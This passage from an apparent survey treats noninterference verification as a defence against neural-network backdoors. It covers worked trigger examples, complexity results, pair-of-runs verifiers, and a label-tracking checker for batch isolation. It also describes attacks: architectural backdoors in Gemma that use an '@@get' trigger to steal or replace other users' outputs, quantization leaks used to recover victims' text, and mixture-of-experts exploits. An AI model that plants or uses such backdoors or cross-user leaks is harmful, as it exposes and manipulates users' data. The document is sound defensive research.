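A network can fail the test even without a correlation. The corner pixel in *BadNets* is dark in every original image. In a simple fully connected network where dark means 0, those images produce no corrections to the weights attached to that pixel, because each correction is proportional to the pixel's value. Unless the training method also shrinks unused weights, they keep their random starting values. Lighting the pixel then shifts the scores by an arbitrary amount, even if nobody has tampered with the network.

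Suppose an honest supplier sells the lender a network that learned to compute a − b + 0.001 · t1 because phone users in the training data repaid slightly more often. An applicant with a = b = 0.5 scores 0 and is refused, but the same applicant on a phone scores 0.001 and is approved. The network has no backdoor, but it violates the policy even if the tester compares only decisions.

Adding a tolerance δ to the policy deals with this. The scores of any two inputs that agree on P may now differ by at most δ. With δ = 0.01, the network without the backdoor passes because metadata changes its score by at most 0.001. The backdoored network fails because the trigger changes its score by 10.

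The tolerance δ has to suit the scale of the network's scores, which the supplier controls. If the supplier divides every score in the backdoored network by 10,000, all its decisions stay the same, but the trigger now moves the score by only 0.001 and the network passes. The tester should therefore set δ relative to the ordinary spread of scores.

Labels can't change by a small amount, so *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) and *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) base the tolerance on the network's confidence. If the network is confident about one input, any sufficiently similar input must get the same label. This rule allows the honest lender's network to change its decision on a near tie, but the backdoored network violates it by refusing the applicant with a = 0.2 and b = 0.7 by a wide margin and approving the same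 person when the trigger is present. A supplier can manipulate confidence, for instance by making the network report low confidence about everything, though a buyer would probably notice.

For models with random outputs, the tolerance applies to probabilities. *AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) combines this tolerance with declassification and a narrow protected output in one definition. The tester specifies a forbidden event, such as the agent choosing a blocked action, and the information that untrusted text may convey. The policy compares an attacker's text with harmless text that conveys the same permitted information, and the probability of the forbidden event may differ by at most ε between the two. *PACE* (2026), a proposal for controlling what agents can do, uses a similar tolerance for secrets, but only as a standard for comparison, not as a property it achieves.

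A policy that allowed violations below a certain frequency would be useless against rare triggers. Alpay and Alpay avoid this problem by requiring the limit to hold for every attacker with realistic computing power, including one who already knows the trigger. But their experiments can test only particular attacks.

### Wurm's metric alternative

Wurm proposes a different kind of tolerance, which compares two groups of inputs as wholes. Each input in either group must have a counterpart in the other group whose output is within δ of its own. The smallest δ that works is the Hausdorff distance between the two sets of outputs.

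In the lender's backdoored network, scores range from −1 to 1 when both metadata bits are 0 and from 9 to 11 when both are 1. The distance is 10, so the network fails for any reasonable δ. The honest network's ranges differ by only 0.001.

But this measure can miss a backdoor completely. A network might compute a − b normally and b − a when both metadata bits are 1. The trigger then reverses the decision for every applicant except those with a = b. The scores range from −1 to 1 in both cases, so the distance is 0. Wurm's measure doesn't require the two inputs to have the same permitted part, so an applicant's score with the trigger can match a different applicant's score without it.

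This suits confidentiality better than integrity, and Wurm presents the measure as a counterpart to privacy audits. Someone who sees only a score from the reversing network can't tell whether the bits were set. But the lender cares whether this applicant gets the right decision. That is a question of integrity, so the tolerance has to apply to paired runs.

Wurm leaves open whether any specification between exact noninterference and the metric version is both meaningful for trained networks and no harder to check than the exact one. The paired tolerance seems to qualify. It follows from exact noninterference, and it implies the metric version as long as the two groups differ only in their untrusted parts. Like exact noninterference, it is a single statement about all pairs of inputs.

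### The trigger condition

Noninterference rules out every kind of influence from the untrusted input, and a backdoor is one particular kind. Wurm defines it for networks that sort inputs into classes. The tester chooses a patch, which is a fixed set of input positions such as the corner of an image, along with a finite list of values that those positions can take. The tester also chooses a set A of inputs and a class j. Write x[τ] for the input x with the patch overwritten by the values τ. The network has a trigger if

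there is some τ such that, for every x in A, the class of x[τ] is j.

In the lender's backdoored network, the patch is the metadata, A contains every possible application, and j is approval. The condition holds with τ = (1, 1), because N is then at least 9 whatever the applicant's income and debts.

Whether a trigger exists can depend on the list of possible values. Suppose a network has one detector that responds when a patch bit is 1 and another that responds when it is 0, and the network outputs class 2 only if neither responds. One of them always responds to a real bit, so no trigger for class 2 exists. But a search that treats the bit as a continuous number can try 0.5, where neither detector responds, and report a trigger that nobody could use. Wurm constructs a case like this and suggests it as one reason why search methods sometimes reconstruct triggers that nobody planted.

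Many backdoors don't meet the condition exactly. The bright pixel in *BadNets* worked on almost every image. Khilar's trigger makes the model agree with whatever the user suggests, so there is no single answer j, and the reversing network above has no fixed answer either. A network without a backdoor can also meet the condition. For example, a payment network that declines every purchase on a card reported stolen has a "trigger" that its owner wants.

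Despite these gaps, the condition has a useful relation to noninterference. Suppose a tester has proved that a patch never affects the class. If some τ forced class j, then for every x in A,

class of x = class of x[τ] = j.

The network would output j for everything in A, even without the trigger. So if the buyer runs the network on two ordinary inputs from A and gets different answers, the proof rules out a trigger in that patch. The argument also works for imperfect triggers. If the corner pixel had no influence but the network still gave the attacker's label to almost every image with the pixel lit, it would give that label to the same images with the pixel dark, which no working digit reader does. The proof applies only to the chosen patch, so it doesn't rule out a trigger in another corner.

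A violation does not imply a trigger, because a violation needs only one pair of inputs, while a trigger has to work throughout A. The honest lender's network violates noninterference for an applicant with a = b = 0.5, but no setting of the metadata forces a decision, since the network always approves an applicant with a = 1 and b = 0 and always refuses one with a = 0 and b = 1. A tester who finds a violation should therefore make the same change to many other inputs. Setting t1 in the honest network changes the decision only for applicants within 0.001 of a tie, whereas setting both bits in the backdoored network changes it for everyone who would otherwise be refused.

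If a trigger τ forces class j, then x[τ] and x′[τ] have the same class for any x and x′ in A. This is the noninterference formula with the roles exchanged. The patch is now the permitted part, held at τ, and the input the network is supposed to use has no effect on the class. When both metadata bits are 1, income and debts still move the score from the lender's network between 9 and 11, but they do not change the decision. A tester who suspects a particular patch value can hold it fixed, vary everything else and see whether the class ever changes. Finding a value to suspect is difficult. Noninterference is a claim about all pairs, but the trigger condition requires one τ that works for every x, and Wurm proves that this is harder to decide under standard assumptions.

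## Can noninterference be proved from a network's weights?

A tester who has the weights can use a verifier, a program that analyzes all pairs of inputs together instead of trying them one at a time. It can either prove that the network satisfies the policy or produce two inputs that violate it. Researchers have done this for networks with up to a few hundred units in a layer, but not for anything close to the size of a language model.

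### Joining two copies

Most verifiers check properties of single runs. The tester specifies a set of inputs and a condition on the output, and the verifier searches the set for an input that breaks the condition. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), a result of "unsatisfiable" means that no such input exists, which proves the property, and a result of "satisfiable" comes with a counterexample.

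Noninterference compares two runs, so the tester first has to turn two runs into one. Self-composition, the two-copy method that Duque Antón and colleagues used on circuits, does this. According to *Products of Recursive Programs for Hypersafety Verification (Extended Version)* (2025), it was also the first method to verify such properties for ordinary programs. For a neural network, the steps are:

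1. Make a second copy of the network with the same weights.
2. Give both copies the same permitted inputs.
3. Give each copy its own untrusted inputs, free to take any allowed value.
4. Ask the verifier whether the two protected outputs can ever differ, or differ by more than the tolerance δ.

The two copies form one larger network, and a single run of it contains two runs of the original. Khedr and Shoukry (2022), in *CertiFair*, a tool for proving that networks treat similar people alike, write this as a change to the weights. Each layer's weight matrix W becomes

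```
W  0
0  W
```

where the zeros keep the copies apart. An extra layer at the end computes the size of the difference d between the outputs, using the identity |d| = ReLU(d) + ReLU(−d). The result is an ordinary ReLU network, so an ordinary verifier can check that its output stays small.

The lender's backdoored network, a − b + 10 · ReLU(t1 + t2 − 1), is small enough to check by hand. Each copy has one ReLU, which is either on or off, so there are four cases. If both are off, both copies compute a − b and the scores are equal. If both are on, all the metadata bits are 1 and the scores are again equal. In the other two cases, only one is on and the scores differ by 10. The verifier could then report a counterexample, such as the applicant with a = 0.2 and b = 0.7, once with both bits set and once with neither. The counterexample includes the trigger, so the tester doesn't have to guess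 it.

With a tolerance of 0.01, the honest network, a − b + 0.001 · t1, passes the same check for every applicant, including untested ones.

Boetius and Leue give a general version of the construction, though they ran no experiments. A small network before the copies generates the inputs to compare, and another after them checks the outputs. Designers choose the weights of these two networks directly, without training, so that they express the policy exactly. If the untrusted field has only a few possible values, the first network can feed each value to its own copy, so the verifier doesn't have to search over the field.

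Wurm shows that noninterference is also a special case of an older question, whether two networks compute the same function. Write p for the permitted inputs, and s and s′ for two settings of the untrusted ones. Define two networks that each receive all three:

N₁(p, s, s′) = N(p, s)

N₂(p, s, s′) = N(p, s′)

The first copy of N ignores s′ and the second ignores s. The copies agree on every input exactly when the untrusted part never changes the output of N. After writing the code that sets up the copies, a tester could therefore use any program that checks whether two networks are equivalent.

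### How hard is the proof?

A network with k ReLUs has up to 2ᵏ on/off combinations, and two copies together have up to 2²ᵏ, or about 10³⁰ when k is 50. Within each combination the network is linear and easy to analyse, so verifiers try to rule out large groups of combinations at once. Wurm's results concern whether any method could always avoid this exponential growth.

Wurm proves that noninterference for ReLU networks is co-NP-complete. The class co-NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "no" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Noninterference is in this class because two inputs are enough to show a violation, which can be checked by running the network on both. No such short proof is known for every "yes", since proving that no violation exists may require covering a huge number of cases. "Complete" means the question is also at least as hard as any other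 in the class. A method that was fast on every network would therefore give fast methods for all of co-NP, which most computer scientists think is impossible.

The proof of hardness turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle is a list of m conditions on some true-or-false variables, and a solution is an assignment that meets all of them. Wurm builds a ReLU network that counts how many conditions an assignment meets, subtracts m − 1 and applies a final ReLU, so its output is 0 unless the assignment meets every condition. If no input is permitted to influence the output, noninterference requires the network to be constant, and it is constant exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A solution works much like a trigger because it is a rare input that changes an output that is otherwise always 0.

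Ordinary robustness certification, which asks whether small changes to one known input can change its label, is in the same class. Using two copies of the network can make a proof much slower, but it doesn't move the problem to a harder class. The tolerance δ doesn't either, because Wurm's general argument for membership in co-NP covers any statement about all pairs of inputs that uses only linear conditions. The same argument allows a stated exception L, as long as L is piecewise linear, as a ReLU network is.

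### Why finding a trigger is harder

The trigger condition requires one patch value τ that forces class j for every input in a set. Wurm proves that deciding whether such a value exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete when each position in the patch has a finite list of possible values. Σ₂ᵖ is one level above NP and co-NP in the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes in which each level adds another alternation between "there is" and "for every".

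A claimed violation of noninterference is easier to confirm than a claimed trigger. A tester can confirm the violation by running the network twice. To confirm a trigger, the tester has to check that it works on every input in the set, which is itself a full verification problem. Finding a trigger also requires a search over possible triggers.

It follows that no method can decide every case with a number of robustness queries that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. Most researchers don't expect such a collapse, which would mean that the hierarchy's higher levels contain nothing new. Wurm concludes that programs which search for candidate triggers and then test them, such as the backdoor detector Neural Cleanse, can't eliminate the search.

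A particular network may still be easy to check, because Σ₂ᵖ-completeness describes the worst case and many instances can be easy. The lender's metadata has only four settings, so four verification queries are enough to determine whether one of them forces approval. A 3 × 3 patch of black or white pixels has 512 settings, which is still manageable. With 256 shades of grey, it has about 4.7 × 10²¹, which is far too many to try one by one.

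A tester can also prove that no trigger exists by finding one input on which every patch value fails. For example, if no setting of the patch makes a certain picture of a seven come out as a two, then no setting forces the label two on all pictures. Checking one picture takes a single ordinary query. This condition is stricter than necessary, because a proof only requires each patch value to fail on some input, and that input can differ from value to value.

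### Triggers that nobody could use

Many search programs treat a trigger as a set of continuous numbers so that they can improve a candidate in small steps. As with the pair of detectors in the previous section, they can then report a value that no real input has. Suppose an honest lender's network computes

a − b + 10 · (t1 − 2 · ReLU(t1 − 0.5)).

The last term is 0 when t1 is 0 or 1, so the metadata bit has no effect on any real application. But at t1 = 0.5 the term is 5, and the network approves everybody. A continuous search would report 0.5 as a perfect trigger. Training does little to prevent this, because if t1 is always 0 or 1 in the training data, nothing corrects the network's behavior in between.

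Values like 0.5 are also why Wurm's proof of hardness doesn't cover continuous triggers. Wurm leaves open whether the problem is equally hard for those triggers.

A noninterference verifier can raise the same false alarm if the tester lets t1 take any value between 0 and 1. The tester can fix this by restricting t1 to the values that can occur, or at least by rounding any reported trigger and running the network again. The problem should be worse for metadata and text than for photographs, where a pixel has 256 possible values and the nearest one is usually close to the value the search found.

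### Early proofs about pairs of runs

The first tools for this kind of proof came from fairness research, where the policy is noninterference and the untrusted input is a sensitive attribute. Khedr and Shoukry trained networks with two hidden layers of 20 or 30 units on four standard datasets about income, credit, reoffending and law school. They divided each input space into one part for each combination of the non-numerical features, and counted the parts in which a verifier proved that changing only a person's sensitive attribute never changed the decision. They then retrained the networks with a penalty for such changes in the decision.

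| Dataset | Parts proved, ordinary training | Parts proved, with penalty | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 1.8% | 97.9% | 84.6% | 82.3% |
| German (credit) | 14.8% | 92.6% | 75.3% | 72.7% |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 47.2% | 100% | 68.3% | 65.1% |
| Law School | 34.2% | 70.1% | 87.6% | 84.9% |

Nobody had put a backdoor in these networks, yet after ordinary training they failed the policy in most of the input space. A failed proof of exact noninterference is therefore very weak evidence of tampering. The penalty results are more encouraging, because a buyer could ask the supplier to train the network to satisfy the policy and then run the verifier on the delivered weights. The proof depends only on the weights, so the buyer wouldn't have to trust the supplier's account of the training.

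Khedr and Shoukry also compared this with checking only inputs near known data. Under one definition of similar people, the verifier found no violation near any of the data points it checked, but it could prove only 57% of the whole input space free of violations. The difference matters for backdoors because an attacker normally chooses a trigger that is absent from ordinary data.

*Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) ignores violations in which the network is unsure of its answer. The researchers joined two copies of each network, which had up to 50 units, and gave them to an existing verifier, Marabou. On the German credit data, Marabou took about 10 seconds to prove that gender never changed a decision made with more than 50% confidence, and about 11 seconds to prove the same for age. On COMPAS, it found violations involving ethnicity at lower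 confidence levels and took 171 minutes to prove there were none above 99.9%.

These tools have trouble with confidence because softmax, the function that computes it, is not piecewise linear. The researchers replaced softmax with an approximation made of straight segments. This is accurate enough for two classes, but with three, as in COMPAS, the confidence can be off by about 0.17. The real network's confidence on the ethnicity counterexample was 96.9%, so the question stayed undecided for confidence levels between 96.9% and 99.9%. The error grows with the number of classes, and the method could handle at most five.

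### Proving that a trigger is absent

Pham and Sun (2022), in *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*, tried to prove directly that networks which read handwritten digits contained no trigger. They checked whether a 3 × 3 patch at any of the 676 possible positions in a 28 × 28 image could force a chosen label. For each position, their program lets the nine pixels take any value and calculates limits on the network's output for each image. If one image can't reach the target label whatever the nine pixels are, the program rules out that position, using the shortcut described above. Otherwise it combines the requirements from all the images and uses a solver to check whether any patch could meet them together.

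They applied this to 51 networks trained on clean data, using up to 100 images and each of the ten labels as a target. In 455 of the 510 cases, the program showed that no patch worked on all the selected images, but a trigger that worked on 99% of them could still exist. The small networks took between 14 seconds and six hours, and the largest, with 1,024 units in each layer, took about four hours.

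To cover imperfect triggers, Pham and Sun added a statistical test. If a trigger worked on 90% of images, it would work on all five images in a random sample about 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59), so the program could clear at most 41% of samples. If it clears significantly more, a trigger with a 90% success rate is very unlikely. They ran the test on six networks with three to five hidden layers of 10 to 50 units. It cleared three of the networks for all ten labels and a fourth for nine. The smallest network took an average of half an hour per label, and another reached the ten-hour limit on every label.

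The program also found two triggers in a clean network, each working on at least 80% of the test images. Pham and Sun suggest that these were universal adversarial perturbations, patterns that fool a network on most inputs even though nobody planted them. Unlike a metadata bit set to 0.5, such a pattern can be usable in practice, so a buyer might want to reject the network anyway.

For comparison, Pham and Sun trained 45 networks with a white square as a planted trigger. The attack failed in 12. In the other 33, the program recovered the exact square, taking 50 seconds on average. The test favoured the program, because they gave it the trigger's size and only images on which they already knew the square worked. A tester who doesn't know the size can use a patch large enough to cover the trigger, but the limits become looser and the program is more often inconclusive. The method mostly doesn't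 cover triggers that change with the image, such as a reflection added to a photograph.

### Why labels are not enough

Label tracking needs only one copy of the network, but it fails because of how a network combines its inputs. A unit in a fully connected layer computes a weighted sum of every output from the layer before:

input to unit j = Σₖ wⱼₖ · (output of unit k)

A label on unit k passes to unit j unless the weight wⱼₖ is exactly zero, which almost never happens in training. After one fully connected layer, every unit carries the label of every input. Convolutional layers combine only neighbouring pixels, so they spread labels more slowly, but a few of them followed by a fully connected layer have the same result. In a language model, the attention layers combine information from each position in the text with information from all the earlier ones, so a label on one word can reach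 the final position in a single layer.

Precise rules help only a little. Suppose the tester labels both metadata bits in the lender's backdoored network. The label reaches the score in every run, even when both bits are 0, because other values of the bits could have switched on the ReLU. The label is correct, but the score of the honest network with the term 0.001 · t1 gets it too, because a label shows only that an influence is possible, not how large it is. An unlabeled output would prove noninterference, but a dense trained network practically never produces one.

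Labels are more useful for questions about a network's structure. A server often processes several users' requests in one batch, and one user's request should never affect another's answer. There should be no path between them, so a label that crosses from one request to another is a clear warning. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey of backdoors built into a network's structure, cites a tool called Batch Isolation Checker and suggests that such label analysis could certify noninterference before a model runs. Such a certificate would not rule out a trigger that acts through the weights on a single request.

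### The largest proofs so far

The newest verifiers replace the label with a numerical upper limit on how far apart the two copies can be at each unit. They calculate this limit directly instead of finding a range for each copy and subtracting. In the honest lender's network, each score can lie between −1 and 1.001, so subtracting the ranges allows a difference of about 2, far above the tolerance. But both copies receive the same a and b, which cancel when the verifier subtracts one formula from the other. This leaves 0.001 times the difference in t1, so the limit is 0.001 and the proof succeeds.

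*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in a tool called TwoSafe. The tool goes through the two copies together, layer by layer, and bounds the values in each copy as well as the difference between them. In the backdoored lender's network, the input to the ReLU can differ by up to 2 between the copies, and that bound alone would allow the scores to differ by 20. But the ReLU's output is always between 0 and 1 in each copy, which lowers the bound on the score difference to 10, the true maximum.

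TwoSafe has verified networks with layers of 500 ReLUs and networks with six layers of 50. Athavale and colleagues put the previous limit for this kind of property at 15 ReLUs. Their test cases included networks in use, such as one that classifies particles at CERN and one that recognises human activity from wearable devices. TwoSafe has also verified networks with up to 561 inputs, not far below the 784 pixels of the digit images that Pham and Sun used.

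The new definition of the property is weaker than the 2024 one. It counts a violation only when the network is confident about both inputs, while the 2024 definition requires confidence about just one. The weaker version suits a system that sends uncertain cases to a person. A trigger that turns a confident refusal into a confident approval would still violate it, but one that produces a wrong answer with low confidence would not.

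*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents SABRE, a tool for problems where the limits are too loose to give an answer. SABRE chooses a unit and splits the problem into two cases, according to which copy has the larger value at that unit. The limits are tighter in each case, and the tool keeps splitting until it proves every case, finds a real violation or runs out of time. On 817 problems involving aircraft collision avoidance, digits, photographs and traffic signs, it solved more than tools that split on the units of each copy separately. SABRE is sound, meaning it never proves a false statement, but it isn't complete, so it sometimes fails to prove a true one.

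Both tools were tested mainly on global robustness, which allows every input to change slightly. A backdoor policy keeps most inputs identical and lets a few change completely, so the tools' size limits don't carry over exactly. When only a few inputs are untrusted, the copies of the network share most of their inputs, which should make verification easier.

A buyer who commissions a new network could also choose a design that is easier to verify. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* describes networks made of learned logic gates instead of weighted sums. Standard logic solvers can directly check pairs of runs of these networks. This doesn't help somebody who has already downloaded an ordinary model.

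*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that properties of a single run are still hard to verify for networks with more than a few million neurons. Proofs about pairs of runs have so far reached only hundreds or thousands of units, while large language models have billions of weights. Attention is also an obstacle. It multiplies computed values by each other, so a language model is not piecewise linear, and neither Wurm's co-NP result nor the methods behind TwoSafe apply to it in their current form. Even a successful proof would describe the network in exact arithmetic, whereas the deployed copy rounds its numbers.

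## Which model backdoors does a noninterference check already catch?

Verifiers that reason about the values of the weights have handled only small networks. The Batch Isolation Checker, a noninterference check from *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), works on much larger models because it mostly ignores those values and looks at which operations the model performs. It proves that people who share a model on a server can't read or change each other's answers.

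### Sharing a batch

A server usually runs requests from several users through the model together, because its processors work more efficiently that way. The requests form a batch, a table of numbers with one row per user. The server then splits the model's output and sends each user one row.

The policy is that each user's output depends only on that user's input. Write xᵢ for user i's row of the batch x, and Nᵢ(x) for user i's output. For every pair of batches x and x′ of the same size:

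if xᵢ = x′ᵢ, then Nᵢ(x) = Nᵢ(x′).

This is the noninterference formula with user i's row as the permitted part and everyone else's rows as the untrusted input. It covers both confidentiality and integrity, because user 2's data must not affect user 1's answer, whether user 1 is stealing the data or user 2 is tampering with the answer.

Ordinary layers satisfy this policy automatically. A layer multiplies the batch X by a weight matrix W:

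(XW)ᵢⱼ = Σₖ Xᵢₖ Wₖⱼ

Every term in the sum comes from row i, so the layer mixes all of one user's numbers with each other but never with another user's. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts*, say that whole language models also keep users' numbers separate, except those with mixture-of-experts layers.

### Backdoors in the model graph

A supplier delivers a model as weights plus a graph, which specifies the operations and how data passes between them. An architectural backdoor is a malicious change to the graph. It can survive complete retraining, because retraining changes the weights but leaves the operations in place. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2023) introduced the idea, with the example of an attacker who publishes open-source code for a model design that other people reuse without knowing it contains a backdoor.

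Küchler and colleagues built architectural backdoors that move data between users. They added operations to Gemma-2B-IT, a small language model from Google, that recognise a trigger such as "@@get" at the start of a prompt. What happens next depends on the attack:

- A get attack copies the victim's output into the attacker's row.
- A set attack replaces the victim's output with the attacker's.
- A steer attack shifts the numbers inside the model that represent the victim's request, which pushes the reply in a chosen direction.

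In one steering example, a user who mentioned a stomach ache received a reply about being reported to the security team. Steering can also make the model repeat the victim's question, which exposes the input as well as the output. The results of steering vary, whereas get and set attacks always work once the trigger is present.

The get and set attacks together add 19 operations to a graph of more than 4,000, and 8 kilobytes to a file of 5.7 gigabytes. Someone reading the graph by hand would probably miss them, and ordinary test prompts don't contain the trigger.

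### A label for every user

The checker uses label tracking. It gives each user in the batch a number and labels every value in the model to record whose input may have influenced it. It stores the labels in shadow tensors, which are tables of the same shape as the model's own tables of numbers. The checker labels the inputs, carries the labels through every operation in the graph, and compares the output labels with the expected ones.

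A complete label would list every user who may have influenced a value, but with 32 users there are more than four billion possible lists. Küchler and colleagues keep only a set of flags, the lowest user number and the highest. The flags record facts such as whether a value is random. When an operation combines two values, their labels combine as follows:

(F, a, b) ⋆ (G, c, d) = (F ∪ G, min(a, c), max(b, d))

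Weights belong to no user. Their label is (∅, +∞, −∞), which leaves any label it combines with unchanged. Suppose a tampered graph multiplies user 1's input x₁ by a weight w and then adds user 2's input x₂:

| Value | Flags | Lowest user | Highest user |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | none | 1 | 1 |
| w | none | +∞ | −∞ |
| w · x₁ | none | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | none | 2 | 2 |
| w · x₁ + x₂ | none | 1 | 2 |
| ReLU(w · x₁ + x₂) | none | 1 | 2 |

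The addition produces the pair (1,2). The two numbers differ, so more than one user may have influenced the value, and the checker raises an alarm if that value reaches any user's output. Later operations can't hide the leak, because combining labels never raises the lowest number or reduces the highest.

With three users, the pair (1,3) doesn't show whether user 2 also contributed, but the value is a leak either way. The checker also raises an alarm if user 1's output carries the pair (2,2), because that means only user 2 influenced it.

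Most operations have simple label rules. ReLU copies the label of its input, and a matrix multiplication combines the labels of all the values it adds. Operations that pick values by position need more care. The checker knows which value the operation picks if the position is a fixed constant, but must assume it could pick any value if the position is random.

A get attack also depends on selecting by position. The tampered graph selects user 1's output if the trigger is absent and user 2's if it is present. Since either is possible, the checker assigns the result the pair (1,2) even if nobody types the trigger. The planted attacks can't work without a path from one user's row to another's, so the checker catches them by construction. Unlike label tracking on a running chip, this analysis covers every input of the chosen size at once.

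The checker can still raise false alarms. If a graph computed x₁ + x₂ − x₂, the result would always equal x₁ but would carry the pair (1,2). Designers of ordinary models have little reason to include such a computation.

Taint explosion doesn't occur here because all the numbers in user 1's row start with the same label, so the results keep that label however the weights mix them.

### A survey of public models

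Küchler and colleagues ran the checker on public Hugging Face models in ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a standard format for storing a model's graph. They took all 519 repositories with permissive licences from one large collection. Many repositories offered the same model at several levels of numerical precision, so the researchers kept only two. This left 1,680 files, about a terabyte of data.

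| Result | Files | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Proved free of leaks between users | 361 | 21% |
| Leak found | 269 | 16% |
| No result | 1,050 | 63% |

To get a result, a file had to pass a validity check, have tables whose sizes the researchers could fix in advance, and contain only operations with a label rule. The researchers also had to determine whether the model used batching and which dimension of its tables separated the users. The 1,050 files without a result failed at one of these steps, so most of the collection has been neither cleared nor flagged. Some of these models may not process batches, in which case the policy doesn't apply to them.

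The checker ran on a cloud server without a graphics processor and took less than 30 minutes on even the largest models. An operator needs to run it only once per model version, before deployment.

The leaks it found were accidental. Küchler and colleagues traced them to an operation called DynamicQuantizeLinear, which saves memory by rounding numbers to 8 bits. An 8-bit number has 256 possible values, so the operation divides the range between the smallest and largest numbers in the table into 255 steps. But it calculates that range across the whole batch, not separately for each user's row.

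Suppose user 1's numbers run from 0 to 1. If they are rounded on their own, the steps are about 0.004 and 0.25 becomes 0.251. If they are rounded together with a row from user 2 that contains a 10, the steps grow to about 0.039 and 0.25 becomes 0.235. User 2's data has changed user 1's computation, and user 1 can learn something about that data from the change.

### From an accidental leak to stolen text

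In *Quantamination*, Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) used this leak to recover other people's text. A year earlier, Küchler and colleagues had thought it might be difficult to exploit.

The attacker shares a batch of two with the victim and sees the probability of the model's top choice for the attacker's next token. The victim's current token affects the rounding, which shifts this probability slightly. The attacker then runs a private copy of the model, tries candidate tokens in the victim's place one at a time, and stops when the probability matches the one observed. The attacker uses a language model to try likely candidates first.

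Foerster and colleagues made 100 attempts in each setting on passages of up to 20 tokens, with a limit of four hours per passage. The accuracy figures exclude attempts that ran out of time.

| Model | Victim's text | Attempts finished | Tokens correct | Average guesses per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-1M | Children's stories | 100 | 100% | 424 |
| TinyStories-1M | WikiText | 12 | 99.6% | 8,095 |
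| TinyStories-1M | News | 8 | 100% | 7,489 |
| Pythia-70M | WikiText | 96 | 99.6% | 1,343 |
| SmolLM2-135M | WikiText | 88 | 100% | 985 |

Guessing at random would take about 25,000 attempts per token. TinyStories-1M did badly on WikiText and news because it was trained on simple children's stories and ranked the right candidates too low.

The attack was less effective on pictures of handwritten digits. If the attacker had a collection that included the victim's picture, they could identify it every time with the two deeper networks. Without that picture in the collection, they guessed the digit correctly 10% to 16% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

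These were small models in controlled conditions. On a commercial service, numerical variation between runs could hide the signal, and Foerster and colleagues saw such variation when they sent one prompt to a hosted model 20 times. But they also found settings that cause the leak in four widely used frameworks (vLLM, SGLang, ONNX Runtime and PyTorch), and one of these settings is the default for one type of quantization in vLLM. Calculating a separate range for each token eliminates the leak.

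The vLLM case also shows that checking a downloaded file can miss a leak. The operator turns on that quantization when starting the server, so it isn't in the graph the supplier delivered. A buyer could prove the file is safe and then introduce the leak while deploying it.

### Competition for experts

Mixture-of-experts models can leak information between users for a different reason. They send each token to only a few of their subnetworks, called experts. Some versions limit how many tokens an expert accepts from one batch, so tokens from different users compete for places.

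*Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (Hayes, Shumailov and Yona, 2024) showed that an attacker can use this limit to change a model's answer to someone else's prompt. In the paper's example, Mixtral-8×7B received the prompt "Solve the following equation: 1+1=" in a batch with seven attacker-controlled inputs. Once the attacker's tokens filled an expert that the victim's prompt needed, the model's most likely answer changed from 2 to 1.

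The standard version of Mixtral doesn't limit how many tokens each expert accepts and isn't vulnerable, so the researchers had to add a limit. The attack worked when each expert accepted up to 40% of the tokens in the batch, but failed at 50% and above. It also failed when the researchers randomised the order of the batch, although this doesn't guarantee protection.

Yona and colleagues used a similar weakness to read a victim's prompt. In their version of Mixtral, each expert took only its highest-scoring tokens from the whole batch. If the attacker guesses the victim's token correctly, the two tokens tie, and their order in the batch decides which gets the expert's last place. The attacker sends the batch twice, reversing the order the second time, and checks whether the guessed token reached the expert only when it came first.

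The attack recovered 996 of 1,000 common English words in full. But the attacker needed a copy of the model and control over the order of the batch. The researchers also used only the first two blocks of Mixtral, limited the guesses to 26 letters and a space, and rounded some of the weights to make ties more likely.

Label tracking should flag mixture-of-experts routing in which each expert selects its own tokens, because the selection compares tokens from every user. Other mixture-of-experts designs may be harder to check because the number of tokens that reach an expert can depend on what users typed, and the checker requires every table to have a fixed size.

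### What a proof covers

Each of the 361 proofs applies to only one set of input sizes. An attacker could add a backdoor that activates only at a particular batch size or prompt length, so Küchler and colleagues advise operators to check every variant they deploy. Operators also have to wait for someone to write label rules for new operations.

The proof assumes the server runs the graph as written. Küchler and colleagues cite earlier work in which a compiler, the program that translates a model for particular hardware, inserted a backdoor into a clean model. The proof also doesn't cover data the server stores between steps or differences in response time. Foerster and colleagues cite an attack that used these timing differences to reconstruct users' prompts from a shared cache.

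Within these limits, an attacker who controls only the trained weights can't make a certified graph pass data from one user to another, however well the trigger is hidden. The label rule for a matrix multiplication doesn't depend on the numbers in the matrix, so the proof still holds if somebody retrains the model without changing its graph.

The policy is also much easier to state than one for a single request. Users who share a batch have no legitimate reason to influence each other, so the tester doesn't need to set a tolerance, allow exceptions or judge which inputs mean the same thing. The server already tracks which row belongs to which user. A backdoor also has no permitted route between users to exploit, unlike in an encryption chip, where the key is allowed to affect the ciphertext.

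### Triggers within one request

The checker can't detect a trigger that affects only the request containing it. The backdoor in the *BadNets* digit reader, for example, is in its weights, so the network has the same graph and gets the same labels as a clean one. If user 1 submits a picture with the corner pixel lit, user 1 gets the wrong digit and user 2's answer doesn't change. The label (1,1) on the wrong digit is correct, since only user 1's picture influenced it. The language model that responds to "Quartz ledger:" would pass for the same reason.

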